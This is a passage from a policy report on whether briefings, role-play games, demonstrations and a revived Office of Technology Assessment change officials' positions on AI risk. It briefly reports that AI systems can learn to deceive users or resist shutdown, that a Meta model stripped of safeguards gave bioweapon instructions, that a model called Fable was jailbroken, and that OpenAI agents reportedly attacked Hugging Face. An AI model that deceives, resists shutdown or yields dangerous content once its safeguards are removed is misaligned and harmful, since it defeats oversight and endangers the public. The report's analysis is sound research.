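This is a large effect for a short conversation with an intern. But few voters or donors will punish a legislator for cosponsoring a veterans' bill, so the legislators who held back probably did so because they weren't sure what the bill did. In the decision formula, E was close to zero or positive, so a small change in belief was enough to get them to cosponsor.

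Zelizer's briefings were critical of one of the bills, which contained a drafting error. Legislators who got those briefings were much less likely to cosponsor or vote for the bill, so the briefings did more than remind them that it existed. This was only one bill, though, and legislators may respond differently to criticism of a bill that their party or donors care about.

The briefings worked best on legislators already inclined to support a bill. Zelizer (2018), in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, found that the briefings drove positions further apart, because likely supporters signed on while likely opponents remained unconvinced. This fits Hall and Deardorff's theory that lobbyists do best by helping their allies. A campaign to inform every legislator about AI could therefore increase the number of active supporters without reducing the opposition.

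**Cues from colleagues.** Legislators also learn from each other. Some of those in the study shared an office, and Zelizer tested whether briefing one affected the other. He used data from the first experiment and from a repeat the following year, which he had designed for this purpose. The effect on an officemate was nearly 80% as large as the effect of a direct briefing. It appeared only for bills that reached the floor, which suggests that legislators look to a colleague only when they have to vote.

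Other research also suggests that legislators take cues from colleagues on the relevant committee. In a discussion published by the Niskanen Center, a think tank, the host describes a study of legislators who join a new committee partway through a term. Colleagues who usually cosponsor bills with them begin voting with them more often on that committee's subjects. Briefing one trusted committee member on AI could therefore influence several votes.

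Cues also make briefings harder to evaluate. Suppose a briefing leads to ten extra cosponsorships per 100 legislators briefed and eight extra per 100 officemates who did not attend. A researcher who compared the two groups would find an effect of two per 100 and conclude that the briefings had barely worked.

Zelizer's third experiment took place in a caucus of first-term legislators from both parties. Members randomly selected bills to discuss at their meetings. Discussing a bill increased both cosponsorship and votes in favour, with the largest increase among legislators from the party opposite the sponsor's. Normally, legislators were less willing to support a bill from the other party even when its sponsor was ideologically close to them, but this reluctance almost disappeared after a discussion.

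Zelizer had no firm explanation for this. Legislators may be more uncertain about bills from the other party, in which case a discussion with the sponsor's colleagues would give them more new information. The private briefings widened disagreement while the group discussions reduced it, which gives someone planning a session on an AI bill some reason to invite both parties together.

### From a decision to a policy

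Hjort and colleagues' second experiment tested whether giving mayors information changed policy. In late 2016, newly elected and re-elected Brazilian mayors attended a convention in Brasília. From a sample of 1,818 of them, the researchers randomly chose 881 to invite to a 45-minute session on research about letters that remind people to pay their taxes. The other 937 were the control group.

The presenter explained how researchers test policies, described the letters and went through the results of several randomised trials. In one trial in Peru, simple reminders increased compliance by 10%, and letters that also mentioned that most people pay on time increased it by 20%. Mayors left with a printed summary. Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked local officials, usually in the finance department, whether the municipality was sending reminders.

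Attending the session raised the chance that a municipality used reminders by 10 percentage points, compared with 32% in the control group. The effect of being invited was smaller, because only 37.9% of the invited mayors came:

0.379 × 10 ≈ 3.8 percentage points

For every 100 invitations, about four more municipalities adopted the policy, which is still an impressive effect for a 45-minute talk. This lower figure is the better starting point for predicting the effect of a briefing, unless the organizers can make officials attend.

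It is less certain which part of the session mattered. The session may have worked by telling some mayors that reminder letters existed, although a third of the control group already used them. It could also have made mayors think more about unpaid taxes in general, but it did not increase the use of financial incentives for paying taxes, another common policy. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that a recommendation with no research behind it might have worked just as well.

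Mayors who could not run again were about as likely to attend, and to adopt the letters, as mayors who could. If the letters had appealed to mayors mainly as a way to win votes, mayors in their last term should have been less interested. Only about 16% of the mayors were in their second and final term, so the comparison could easily miss a moderate difference.

Information changed policy so directly partly because a Brazilian mayor can start sending letters without anyone else's agreement, whereas a legislator needs other members' votes to pass a bill. A hypothetical example applies the Brazilian rates to a 100-seat chamber, where a bill needs 51 votes and researchers invite every member who does not yet support it.

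| | Bill starts with 45 supporters | Bill starts with 49 supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Members invited | 55 | 51 |
| Members who attend (37.9%) | about 21 | about 19 |
| Members who change position (10% of those) | about 2 | about 2 |
| Final supporters | 47 | 51 |
| Result | fails | passes |

The sessions persuade officials equally well in both cases, but they change the law only in the second. Counting only laws would make the first set of sessions look useless, while the two sets would look the same if a study counted only the officials persuaded.

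### How much of this applies to AI?

Hjort and colleagues chose to tell the Brazilian mayors about a policy that was cheap, supported by several randomised trials and not obviously politically sensitive. They say this probably made it easier for new beliefs to turn into policy. Zelizer likewise limited his experiments to subjects with broad support in both parties, because he was cautious about interfering with real legislation. Both choices were sensible, but they mean that neither researcher tested the effect of information under the conditions that make frontier AI rules difficult to pass.

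Nobody can run a randomised trial of whether advanced AI will escape human control. The specialists in the Institute for Security and Technology's survey disagreed widely about how likely that is, so an official may hear one expert confidently warn of the risk and another dismiss it just as confidently.

A rough calculation shows how this could play out. Assume that officials always move a third of the way toward the latest expert, as the Brazilian officials did on average after reading a study. An official who puts the chance of a disaster at 5% meets a safety researcher who puts it at 35%, and moves to 15%. Then a company's expert says that the chance is practically zero:

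15 − (15 ÷ 3) = 10%

A second meeting with the company brings the official down to 6.7%, close to where they started. Real officials may give less weight to an expert with money at stake, or to the second person who makes the same point. If they don't, a single briefing will have little lasting effect on an official who meets with companies every month. Zelizer found that legislators respond to repeated messages, which also favours whoever can afford to keep sending them.

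The other large difference between these experiments and AI regulation is the opposition an official may face. No organised group opposes reminder letters, and a mayor who adopts them gets more revenue. A legislator who sponsors a frontier AI bill may face a well-funded opponent at the next election. Neither Hjort nor Zelizer tested whether information can outweigh a threat like that. Their results show that officials often lack information they would use if they had it. This applies to officials with no personal reason to oppose a rule, who exist in AI policy too, particularly on bills that have attracted little lobbying. The experiments give no reason to expect an effect of the same size on an official whose donors oppose a bill.

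Zelizer's critical briefing on the bill with a drafting error may be the closest match to AI, because AI bills depend on definitions and thresholds that few legislators can check. A legislator who already wants to regulate frontier models has little reason to resist learning that a definition would cover ordinary statistical software, or that a computing threshold will soon miss dangerous models. Experts are also more likely to agree on such points than on the probability of a catastrophe. In the formula, this information changes r and C, the rule's effectiveness and cost, rather than p.

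Opponents of a bill can also use this kind of information. Zelizer's briefing reduced support for a flawed bill, and nearly every AI bill has some flaw that a company's lobbyist could accurately point out. Legislators who learn about a flaw may drop the bill, but they could amend it instead if they also received corrected wording. Zelizer did not test briefings that included a correction, so we can't tell from his results how many of the lost cosponsors a correction would have kept.

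## What have briefings, exercises and demonstrations achieved?

Unlike Zelizer, most people who inform officials about AI risk don't use random assignment. They brief whoever will meet them and report what happened next. ControlAI has published unusually detailed figures about its UK campaign.

### ControlAI's campaign, step by step

ControlAI is a non-profit that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence. Its staff contact British politicians without an introduction and brief those who agree to meet. They ask each politician to sign a statement, then encourage those who sign to speak publicly and act in Parliament. ControlAI had 9 to 15 employees in 2025 and early 2026, of whom about three worked on the UK campaign.

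*What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) describes a briefing campaign that began without any contacts in Parliament. García Martínez first approached politicians with a known interest in AI, but this was slow. Cold emails worked better than she expected. Most MPs have three to five staff, who mainly handle constituency work, and some members of the House of Lords have none, so many politicians welcomed a 45-minute briefing. She kept writing to people who did not reply, and tried to end each meeting by asking which colleagues might be interested.

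García Martínez reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that she gave 140 first briefings between September 2024 and February 2026. Politicians attended 126, and only staff attended the other 14. MPs made up 42% of the sample, peers 35%, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures 22%.

The statement's signatories note that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. They say that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". They ask the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI, but do not mention a ban.

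García Martínez found the first ten signatures the hardest to get, because early supporters had no example to follow. Support then grew steadily to 40 or 50. After that, signatories began introducing colleagues, more constituents wrote to their MPs, and each new signature took less work.

ControlAI's campaign had 125 signatories by May 5, 2026, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures, according to an evaluation by lgonza and a co-author on the Effective Altruism Forum. They also report that about 48.5% of the politicians who had not supported the campaign before a meeting signed after it. A year earlier, García Martínez had put the rate at one in three.

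These numbers imply that many signatures did not come from briefings. The evaluators count a little over 160 meetings. Even if each one was with a politician who had not yet signed, they would have produced only about 78 signatures:

0.485 × 160 ≈ 78

The other 47 or so must have signed by email or before their meeting began. The evaluators attribute only 5 to 10 signatures to constituents' emails alone. Some of the rest may have followed colleagues, as the legislators in Zelizer's officemate experiment did. If so, the conversion rate understates what the briefings achieved. But some of these politicians may have agreed with the statement before they heard from ControlAI.

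### From signatures to bills

Two House of Lords debates in January 2026 dealt with superintelligence. In one, a peer asked the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in the UK and champion an international ban (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

In March, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, a signatory, proposed amendment NC12 to a cybersecurity bill. The amendment would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency that threatened critical infrastructure, national security or many lives. ControlAI helped to draft it, and 11 MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. The evaluators call this the first time that Parliament has considered such powers. This overstates what happened, because any MP can propose an amendment and the House had not yet discussed this one when the evaluators wrote in May.

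On September 8, Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. ControlAI wrote the bill, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. It would create criminal offences, restrict precursors to superintelligence and require the government to seek a worldwide ban. The purpose clause in ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* also covers monitoring. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill and to use the UK's 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international agreement.

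The government declined to back the ban. Sobel had used the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbench MP a short speech in favour of a new law (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The second reading was set for November 13, but such bills very rarely become law without government support because they get little parliamentary time. Ministers were still "exploring" narrower measures against national security risks (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). In July, a minister had told the Lords about a separate "regulation for growth Bill" that would help the country benefit from AI (Westminster Brief, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

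By the end of November, Burnham sounded much more worried. He told a parliamentary committee that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, and said he wanted a G20 agreement. According to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*, he called for human control of AI systems, openness from developers, independent assessment and public benefit, but did not propose a ban.

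In September, ControlAI's supporters asked for a G20 agreement, and in November Burnham proposed one. This is no stronger evidence of influence than a match between a company's request and the text of a bill. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that Burnham gave other reasons, citing a letter from the government's AI Security Institute and evidence that AI had assisted a cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry. ControlAI may have made MPs more receptive to these arguments, but Burnham might have said the same if it had never existed.

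### Canada and the United States

ControlAI has used the same approach abroad. In Canada, one employee met 100 lawmakers in about nine months. Andrea (2026), who works for ControlAI, credits this with a series of parliamentary hearings on AI risk and superintelligence. Two ControlAI staff and several prominent critics of AI development testified. A hearing shows that a committee considered the subject, but these witnesses included the people who had asked lawmakers to consider it.

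In the United States, the equivalent of 1.2 full-time employees briefed 18 members of Congress and staff at more than 90 congressional offices in about nine months. The evaluators give no conversion rate for either country.

In September 2026, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar presented their own bill to ban superintelligence. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). ControlAI has said it works with legislators in other countries on similar bans. This does not establish that ControlAI's briefings led to the Sanders and Casar bill, since Sanders had access to many other people with the same concerns, including some who build these systems.

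### What the briefers say worked

García Martínez begins by showing politicians the one-sentence statement on extinction risk from 2023 and the names of the scientists and chief executives who signed it, because she lacks the authority to convince them herself that AI could cause extinction. Politicians read down the list, and some notice Bill Gates. By then they want to know why these people are worried, and she can explain how developers train AI systems.

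She uses comparisons that politicians can repeat. Engineers have to show that a bridge will bear its load before the public uses it, and drug companies have to test a medicine before they sell it, so she argues that AI developers should have to demonstrate safety first. She brings newspaper articles and polls as evidence that voters care, and politicians often ask to keep the articles. She avoids jargon and keeps about 80% of her pitch the same while testing changes to the rest.

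One politician interrupted her to ask what they could do about the problem: "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do." She now mentions possible next steps much earlier. The politician's difficulty corresponds to r in the decision formula rather than p.

García Martínez had expected large differences between the parties but found few. A politician's background mattered more than party, for example having a degree in computer science, experience of environmental policy or a child who worked in technology. She advises giving every party the same message, admitting uncertainty and saying when a question is outside one's expertise.

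Her account is useful partly because she discounts compliments from British politicians, who tend to be polite, and judges a meeting by what they do afterwards, such as signing the statement or introducing a colleague. But ControlAI did not compare pitches systematically. A briefer who gives a hundred talks while public concern is rising will see better results even if the talks never improve, and may attribute them to the last change she made to her pitch.

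### What officials did not know

García Martínez estimated in 2025 that 80% to 85% of the politicians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI, and that most of these had used a chatbot only for simple tasks, if at all. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" A politician assured her that if a company built something too dangerous, its board would stop it. Many were surprised to learn that training can lead an AI system to deceive its users or resist being shut down without anyone programming it to.

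She also quotes an American advocate, writing as Mass_Driver, who says that at least five congressional offices, including some Judiciary Committee members' offices, were very surprised to hear that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers. A member of the House did not know that people cannot simply read how a large language model reaches its answers. The director of a district office asked for material to help explain what a data centre is.

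These stories support the surveys in which officials said they felt poorly informed, and they add evidence of actual mistakes. But they may overstate the problem, because advocates remember the most striking mistakes and politicians who already understood AI had less reason to accept a briefing. Some of the missing knowledge also matters more than the rest. A legislator who doesn't know about the gap in whistleblower law could leave it open, whereas a district office director can do the job without knowing much about data centres.

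### How much did the campaign cause?

The evaluators belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff founded and that collaborates with ControlAI. ControlAI also supplied much of the data and commented on a draft. The evaluators disclose all of this and invite criticism. The connection matters most where they had to use judgement, such as when they chose eight other campaigns for comparison and rated how much each asked of politicians.

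They estimate that ControlAI reached 8.9% of all parliamentarians. That figure implies a total of about 1,400 politicians, which is roughly the size of the two Houses at Westminster. But the 125 signatories include 32 from the devolved legislatures. The Commons has 650 members, the Lords had about 800, and the three devolved legislatures had 279 between them at the time of the count. The shares should therefore be

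93 ÷ (650 + 800) ≈ 6.4% at Westminster

125 ÷ (650 + 800 + 279) ≈ 7.2% overall

This is still impressive for three people, but it removes most of the advantage over the evaluators' comparison, a pledge on Palestine that 6.8% of local councillors signed.

One study concludes that ControlAI recruited politicians at or near the fastest rate of any campaign it examined. Two of the eight campaigns are hard to compare because one collected pledges from voters and the other from councillors. Three others sought commitments from MPs, which allows a closer comparison. Zero Hour campaigns for a climate and nature bill, the People's Pledge wanted a referendum on the EU, and Friends of the Earth's Big Ask called for a climate law. About half of ControlAI's 93 signatories at Westminster are MPs.

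| Campaign | MPs | Months | MPs per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | about 47 | 16 | 2.9 |
| Zero Hour | 192 | 66 | 2.9 |
| People's Pledge | 87 | 12 | 7.3 |
| The Big Ask | 412 | 42 | 9.8 |

By this measure, ControlAI was no faster than Zero Hour and much slower than the others. If its campaign began in September 2024, when García Martínez started asking for signatures, the rate falls to about 2.3. In the evaluators' defence, the other three campaigns had advantages. Most MPs already knew about climate change and the EU, while few had heard of superintelligence. The Big Ask also had 10 to 20 people working on Parliament and 200,000 members of the public writing letters. But Zero Hour was at least as fast as ControlAI with one or two parliamentary staff.

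The evaluation does not give the number of politicians who ignored ControlAI's emails. According to Andrea, the campaign began with cold outreach to all UK lawmakers, so most of them had not had a meeting by May 2026. Those who did were probably more curious or worried than the others, so the 48.5% can't be used to predict how many of the rest would sign after a briefing.

Staffers and MPs warned ControlAI that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction", and early signatories did risk looking foolish. Otherwise, signing carries little political risk. Labour promised binding regulation of the most powerful AI models in its 2024 manifesto, so a Labour MP who signs is supporting the party's own policy, and an opposition MP can criticise the government for not delivering it. About half of the Westminster signatories are peers, who never face voters, and no British equivalent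 of Leading the Future threatens the MPs. In the decision formula, E was probably close to zero for many signatories, as it was for the legislators who sponsored the veterans' bills Zelizer studied.

The September letter is better evidence of commitment because its signatories asked for a ban that the government opposed. If all of the roughly 70 signatories had already signed the statement, about three quarters of ControlAI's supporters at Westminster were willing to call for the ban too. Voting for it against party orders would show stronger commitment.

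**Rising concern.** García Martínez acknowledges that sexualised deepfakes and the visible pace of AI development also drew politicians to the issue. Political interest grew stronger later in 2026. Burnham said in November that it was "unbelievable" how fast AI had grown in importance as an issue since he took office in July. A campaign running during such a period will gain supporters even if its briefings have no effect.

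Rising concern does not fully explain the signatures, though. ControlAI had 125 signatories in early May. Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, still put the number at "more than 125" in late July, just after news broke that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Sobel used a similar figure when he wrote about his bill. If bad news alone produced signatures, the total should have jumped, but ControlAI may have stopped updating the figure or turned its attention to the ban.

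In a country where it has just started, the organisation could separate its own effect from the trend at almost no cost. For example, with invented numbers, it could write to 300 randomly chosen legislators in the first six months and another 300 later. If 30 of the first group and 12 of the second had signed by the end of those six months, the contact would have produced about 18 signatures, and the other 12 would have come anyway. Some of those 12 might also be due to the campaign, because legislators talk to each other.

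### Lobbying for a contested view

Critics can object that ControlAI lobbies for a disputed opinion and presents it as information. García Martínez assumes that nobody can develop superintelligence safely, a much stronger claim than that it might be dangerous. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers' median estimate of the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5%, and their mean estimate was 16.2%. Politicians who see a list of famous people who signed a warning also don't learn who declined to sign it.

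She answers the charge of hype by saying that the warnings also come from scientists such as Yoshua Bengio and from employees who gave up valuable shares to speak freely, not only from executives with something to sell. Several politicians told her that technology companies often lobby them about AI's benefits, and that they found it refreshing to hear about risks. Lord McNally, who sits on a Lords committee that deals with digital policy, said in June 2026 that its AI briefings "seemed to come from two directions", one of them the technology sector (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

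Both points have some merit. A 5% chance of human extinction would justify strict rules if the rules worked, so politicians can support ControlAI's original statement without accepting its view of superintelligence. To support a permanent ban, they need something closer to that view. Officials who learned the median and spread of expert estimates could choose better between the statement and a ban.

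ControlAI accepts that signatures are not laws, but argues that politicians will not spend money or political capital on a problem most of them have never heard of, so awareness has to come first. The Big Ask campaign offers some support for this argument. A climate bill was in the government's programme 18 months after the campaign began, and became law two years after that. But the Big Ask's motion was signed by 412 MPs, or 64% of the Commons, while ControlAI has signatures from about 7% of MPs.

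Supporters may also want different things from the same statement. Luciana Berger, a peer who leads the campaign in Parliament, told Ahmed that success would mean recognising superintelligence as a security threat, putting guardrails in place and making "serious and significant investment in U.K. sovereign AI capabilities". Depending on what the country built, that investment could speed up the development that ControlAI wants to stop.

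### Advocacy or more research?

García Martínez argues that AI governance needs more people to brief politicians. Mass_Driver estimated in 2025 that US AI governance had three researchers for every advocate. Mass_Driver thought this ratio was backwards, arguing that the main problem is companies' bad incentives, which papers do not change. García Martínez puts less weight on the ratio, but agrees that publishing a paper seldom gets its message to a politician whose small team has no time to read it.

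The case for briefing officials is strong where researchers already agree on something that officials haven't heard about. The gap in whistleblower protection is a good example, because staff can understand it in five minutes and a legislator can propose a remedy.

The case for briefings is weaker where nobody knows what the rule should be. Sobel's bill would cover AI that can seriously damage national security through its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities". A regulator would have to recognise such a system before anyone finished building it, and nobody has a reliable test for that. Further briefings could win the bill more supporters without solving this problem.

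A briefing that convinces members of Congress that AI is powerful, but not that it is hard to control, might also just make more of them want the US to develop it before China does.

### Role-play exercises

Some researchers think officials will understand AI policy better if they make the decisions themselves, even in a game. *Intelligence Rising* is a role-play exercise about a race to build AI powerful enough to transform society. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024), three people who designed and ran the game describe what they learned from 43 sessions between September 2020 and July 2024.

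Players form four teams. Two represent governments, usually the United States and China, and two represent technology companies. In each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions and decides how to divide its research effort among AI technologies. Players can propose almost anything, such as a treaty, a cyberattack or a new law, and can keep some decisions secret. All four teams commit to their choices before they learn what the others have done. A facilitator then works out the results from each team's budget and its military, cyber and diplomatic strength, sometimes rolling dice. The limit of two actions forces the government teams to neglect some problems, much as real governments do.

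In most sessions, competition between the companies led them to cut corners on safety while they assured governments that safety came first. Governments reacted slowly. Companies and governments usually split into an American and a Chinese bloc, and the losing bloc sometimes attacked to stop its rival from deploying the most advanced system. Good outcomes almost always required cooperation between competitors. In almost every game, facilitators explicitly gave the leading team the choice to delay deployment, but no team ever delayed because of imminent safety concerns.

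Gruetzemacher and colleagues also concluded that changing how companies and governments develop AI takes "more than just providing information or engaging in lobbying efforts". They think advocates have to change the incentives these actors face. The conclusion is notable because they spent four years running an educational game, but it is their judgement and not a result they measured.

The sessions are weak evidence about what real governments would do. The facilitators decided the outcome of most actions, so a race could end badly partly because they expected it to. They deliberately made AI progress in the game faster than their own median forecasts so that players would take rapid progress seriously, though they later found that actual progress was closer to the game's pace than they had expected. American and European players usually played the Chinese teams. Players who deploy a dangerous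 system also risk only losing the game. A real executive might be more frightened, or under even more pressure to go ahead.

Few of the players seem to have been officials. Five sessions took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI risk. The other 38 were for existing groups:

| Type of group | Games |
|---|---|
| Think tanks and NGOs | 7 |
| University courses | 7 |
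| Other training courses | 6 |
| Student groups | 6 |
| AI companies | 4 |
| Academic groups | 3 |
| Insurance companies | 2 |
| Other | 3 |

At least 39 of the 43 games included someone who worked in AI development or governance, or was training to. So many players needed the lesson less than a typical legislator would.

The paper reports what the facilitators learned and leaves the game's effect on players to a later study. The evidence for the facilitators' conclusions is also limited, because they filled in a record form for only 17 of the games and relied on memory and a few client reports for the rest. They noticed that players knew more about AI risk in later years, but the release of ChatGPT may explain that. Researchers could test whether the game teaches officials anything by running it for half of a group of legislative staff, giving the other half a written briefing that takes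 the same amount of time, and later asking both halves to find the weaknesses in a draft bill.

### Demonstrations and closed briefings

A demonstration lets officials see what an AI system can do instead of relying on a description. García Martínez jokes that a robot doing a backflip conveys more about the coming changes than any polished pitch. Politicians who had asked ChatGPT for a speech in their own style were often surprised by the result, but she did not think this gave them a real sense of how the technology would develop.

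In May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal opened a hearing by playing a software clone of his voice reading remarks written by ChatGPT. He asked what would have happened if the fake had endorsed Ukraine's surrender. In September he and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing system for advanced AI, which Congress has not enacted. The recording got plenty of attention, but it isn't evidence that demonstrations create concern, because Blumenthal was already concerned when he arranged it.

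That same September, at a closed Senate forum, the technology critic Tristan Harris described a more alarming test. His team had cheaply removed the safeguards from a Meta model, which then gave instructions for making a biological weapon. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly answered that people could already find such instructions online. A demonstration of the model alone could not settle the disagreement, because senators also needed to know how much further someone could get with the model than with a search engine.

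Amazon's jailbreak of Fable had a much clearer effect, reportedly prompting the export order of June 2026. The dispute that followed was partly about whether other public models could do the same. A demonstration for officials should therefore compare the model with other models and with what a person can do without AI.

Closed briefings are harder to assess because they leave little for outsiders to examine. Privacy has advantages, since García Martínez found that politicians valued a chance to ask "silly questions". Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks and left Google to warn about AI, gave members of Congress a closed briefing in September 2026. In the same month, Sanders and Casar presented their bill and President Trump signed the accord with AI companies, so a member who took a new position in October might have had several reasons. Asking members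 for an anonymous estimate of the risk before and after Hinton spoke would at least have shown whether their stated beliefs changed.

### Before and after a talk at Harvard

On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke to a public audience for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote on the danger of superintelligence. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

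About 180 people attended. Before and after the event, they could fill in an anonymous survey about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power if companies developed it largely unimpeded. Kestin and Soares matched the answers of 89 people who completed both surveys. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. In this group, 29 people raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 did not change it.

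| How much they had heard about the topic | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The short interval is the study's main strength. Very little could have happened in the outside world during an hour at Harvard, so something about the event almost certainly changed the answers. ControlAI's signatures, by contrast, accumulated over more than a year of alarming news.

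It is less clear what raised the estimates. Soares's arguments may have persuaded people, or people may have felt, even in an anonymous survey, that they were expected to give a higher number after listening to him. Confidence rose along with the estimates, which Kestin and Soares see as a sign that people really changed their minds, but a skilled speaker with a weak argument could produce the same pattern. The survey also can't show whether anyone still held the new view a month later.

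The 89 people were not typical even of the audience. Another 40 completed only the first survey, and they may have been less interested or less convinced. If none of them changed their estimate, the share who raised it falls from 33% to 22%:

29 ÷ (89 + 40) ≈ 22%

None of this measures whether anyone changed their public position. Agreement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose only from 93% to 96%, because nearly all respondents already agreed. The respondents were also not officials, who would have had to consider what their party, donors and voters might think of their answer.

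The differences by familiarity are the most relevant result for people who brief officials, because most of the politicians García Martínez met knew little about AI. The newcomers at Harvard may have moved furthest because they had the most to learn, or because they had heard the fewest objections. If the second explanation is right, a politician who moves 12 points after a briefing could move back after a good talk from a sceptic. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning newcomers to hear Soares or a sceptic first and the other a week later, and surveying them after each talk.

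## Can governments build technical understanding of their own?

In late 2026, AI company lobbyists were circulating a draft bill in Congress, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026). The bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. A legislator who had been to a good briefing might notice that this is a high threshold, but working out what it would exclude takes longer. Someone has to check which of the past year's incidents would have met it and whether any test could show that harm from an unreleased model is "imminent", then write better wording.

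An expert on the staff can check the lobbyist's claims, draft an alternative, and still be there when the next version arrives, while a briefer has usually left by then. *The New Republic*'s "It's Time to Bring Back Congress's Nerd Squad" argues that Congress already gets plenty of advice and mainly lacks people who can sort it. If a safety researcher and a company's expert give an official opposite estimates of a risk, someone who can tell the official which estimate has better support would probably help more than a third visitor with another estimate.

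### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 because most of its technical advice came from the executive branch. Senator Edward Bartlett had complained in 1963 that committees relied on "the very scientists who will spend the money", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. A board of twelve legislators, split evenly by chamber and party, oversaw the office. In just over two decades it produced about 750 publications, including full assessments, background papers and workshop proceedings. The assessments set out Congress's options without recommending one.

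In 1980, for example, Congress was considering a bill to make manufacturers add chemical markers to explosives so that police could trace them after a bombing. Manufacturers said the markers were expensive and didn't work. OTA found that the markers could help the police but raised real concerns about safety and cost. Its findings gave legislators better estimates of r and C in the decision formula. Congress rejected the requirement, as the manufacturers wanted, so we can't tell from the result whether OTA changed any votes.

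OTA's work on lie detectors is better evidence. In 1983 the Reagan administration wanted to use them more widely to find out who was leaking secrets. OTA concluded that the machines could register stress but could not reliably show whether lying had caused it. Congress temporarily blocked the expansion, and The New Republic reports that Congress used OTA's findings again when it restricted lie detector tests by private employers. Some members may have asked for the study because they already opposed the policy, but it still gave them an argument that the administration could not easily dismiss.

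Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1995, after Republicans led by Newt Gingrich won both chambers. Moran (2026), in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, blames conservative hostility to a source of advice independent of industry. Many Republicans did think OTA was biased, especially after it criticised President Reagan's plan for a missile shield. But as early as 1979, Jim Sasser, a Democratic senator, had passed on colleagues' complaints that OTA duplicated other agencies' work and that its reports went unused. Two Republicans, Amo Houghton and Henry Hyde, tried to save most of its staff in 1995.

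Both supporters and critics complained that OTA was slow. A report could take 18 months or more, and Congress had sometimes decided by then. But the main argument against OTA in 1995 was that it duplicated other agencies' work. Ron Packard, the Republican who led the House subcommittee responsible for Congress's own budget, said that OTA had done a good job but that the Congressional Research Service and the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office) could do the same work.

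Neither the Congressional Research Service (CRS) nor GAO inherited OTA's staff. CRS went on answering members' questions. GAO, which mainly audits federal programmes, began assessing technologies in 2002 with a $500,000 pilot on biometric border checks. It had published 16 assessments by April 2020. In 2019 it set up a dedicated science and technology team. That team has since grown from 49 people to more than 100, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. The number of committee staff in Congress fell by 38% between 1981 and 2015, which left fewer people to read the assessments and turn them into law.

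### Should Congress revive it?

On October 29, 2026, four House Democrats and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced a bill to bring OTA back as the Congressional Office of Technology. Congress never repealed the 1972 law, so the bill only has to amend it. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Seeks to Revive Congressional Technology Office* describes several provisions that respond to the old complaints. Any member could request technical help without the board's approval, and the office would have 14 days to answer. The board would have to balance formal assessments between the parties as far as practicable and publish a yearly count of each party's requests.

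The bill doesn't provide any money. The most recent request for the office was $6 million, FedScoop's *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* reports. OTA cost $22 million a year when it closed, or about $45 million in today's dollars. Hyde said at the time that it had 190 jobs, so the cost per job in today's money was about $237,000, and $6 million would pay for

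6,000,000 ÷ 237,000 ≈ 25 jobs

If each of the 535 members of Congress made two requests a year, each employee would have to answer about 43, nearly one a week, on top of any long assessments. Zach Graves, who has argued for rebuilding the office since 2018, told Transformer that a modern equivalent would cost closer to $100 million.

Opponents of reviving the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) say the Government Accountability Office (GAO) already does its work. GAO told Duffany (2025), for *Bring back the OTA*, that it had published close to 40 technology assessments since 2019, and its chief scientist said it could meet "almost any congressional S&T need". GAO also writes short explainers, including a two-page one on AI agents. These are useful to a member of Congress who is new to the subject, but two pages are too few to help a committee judge whether a bill defines an AI agent well.

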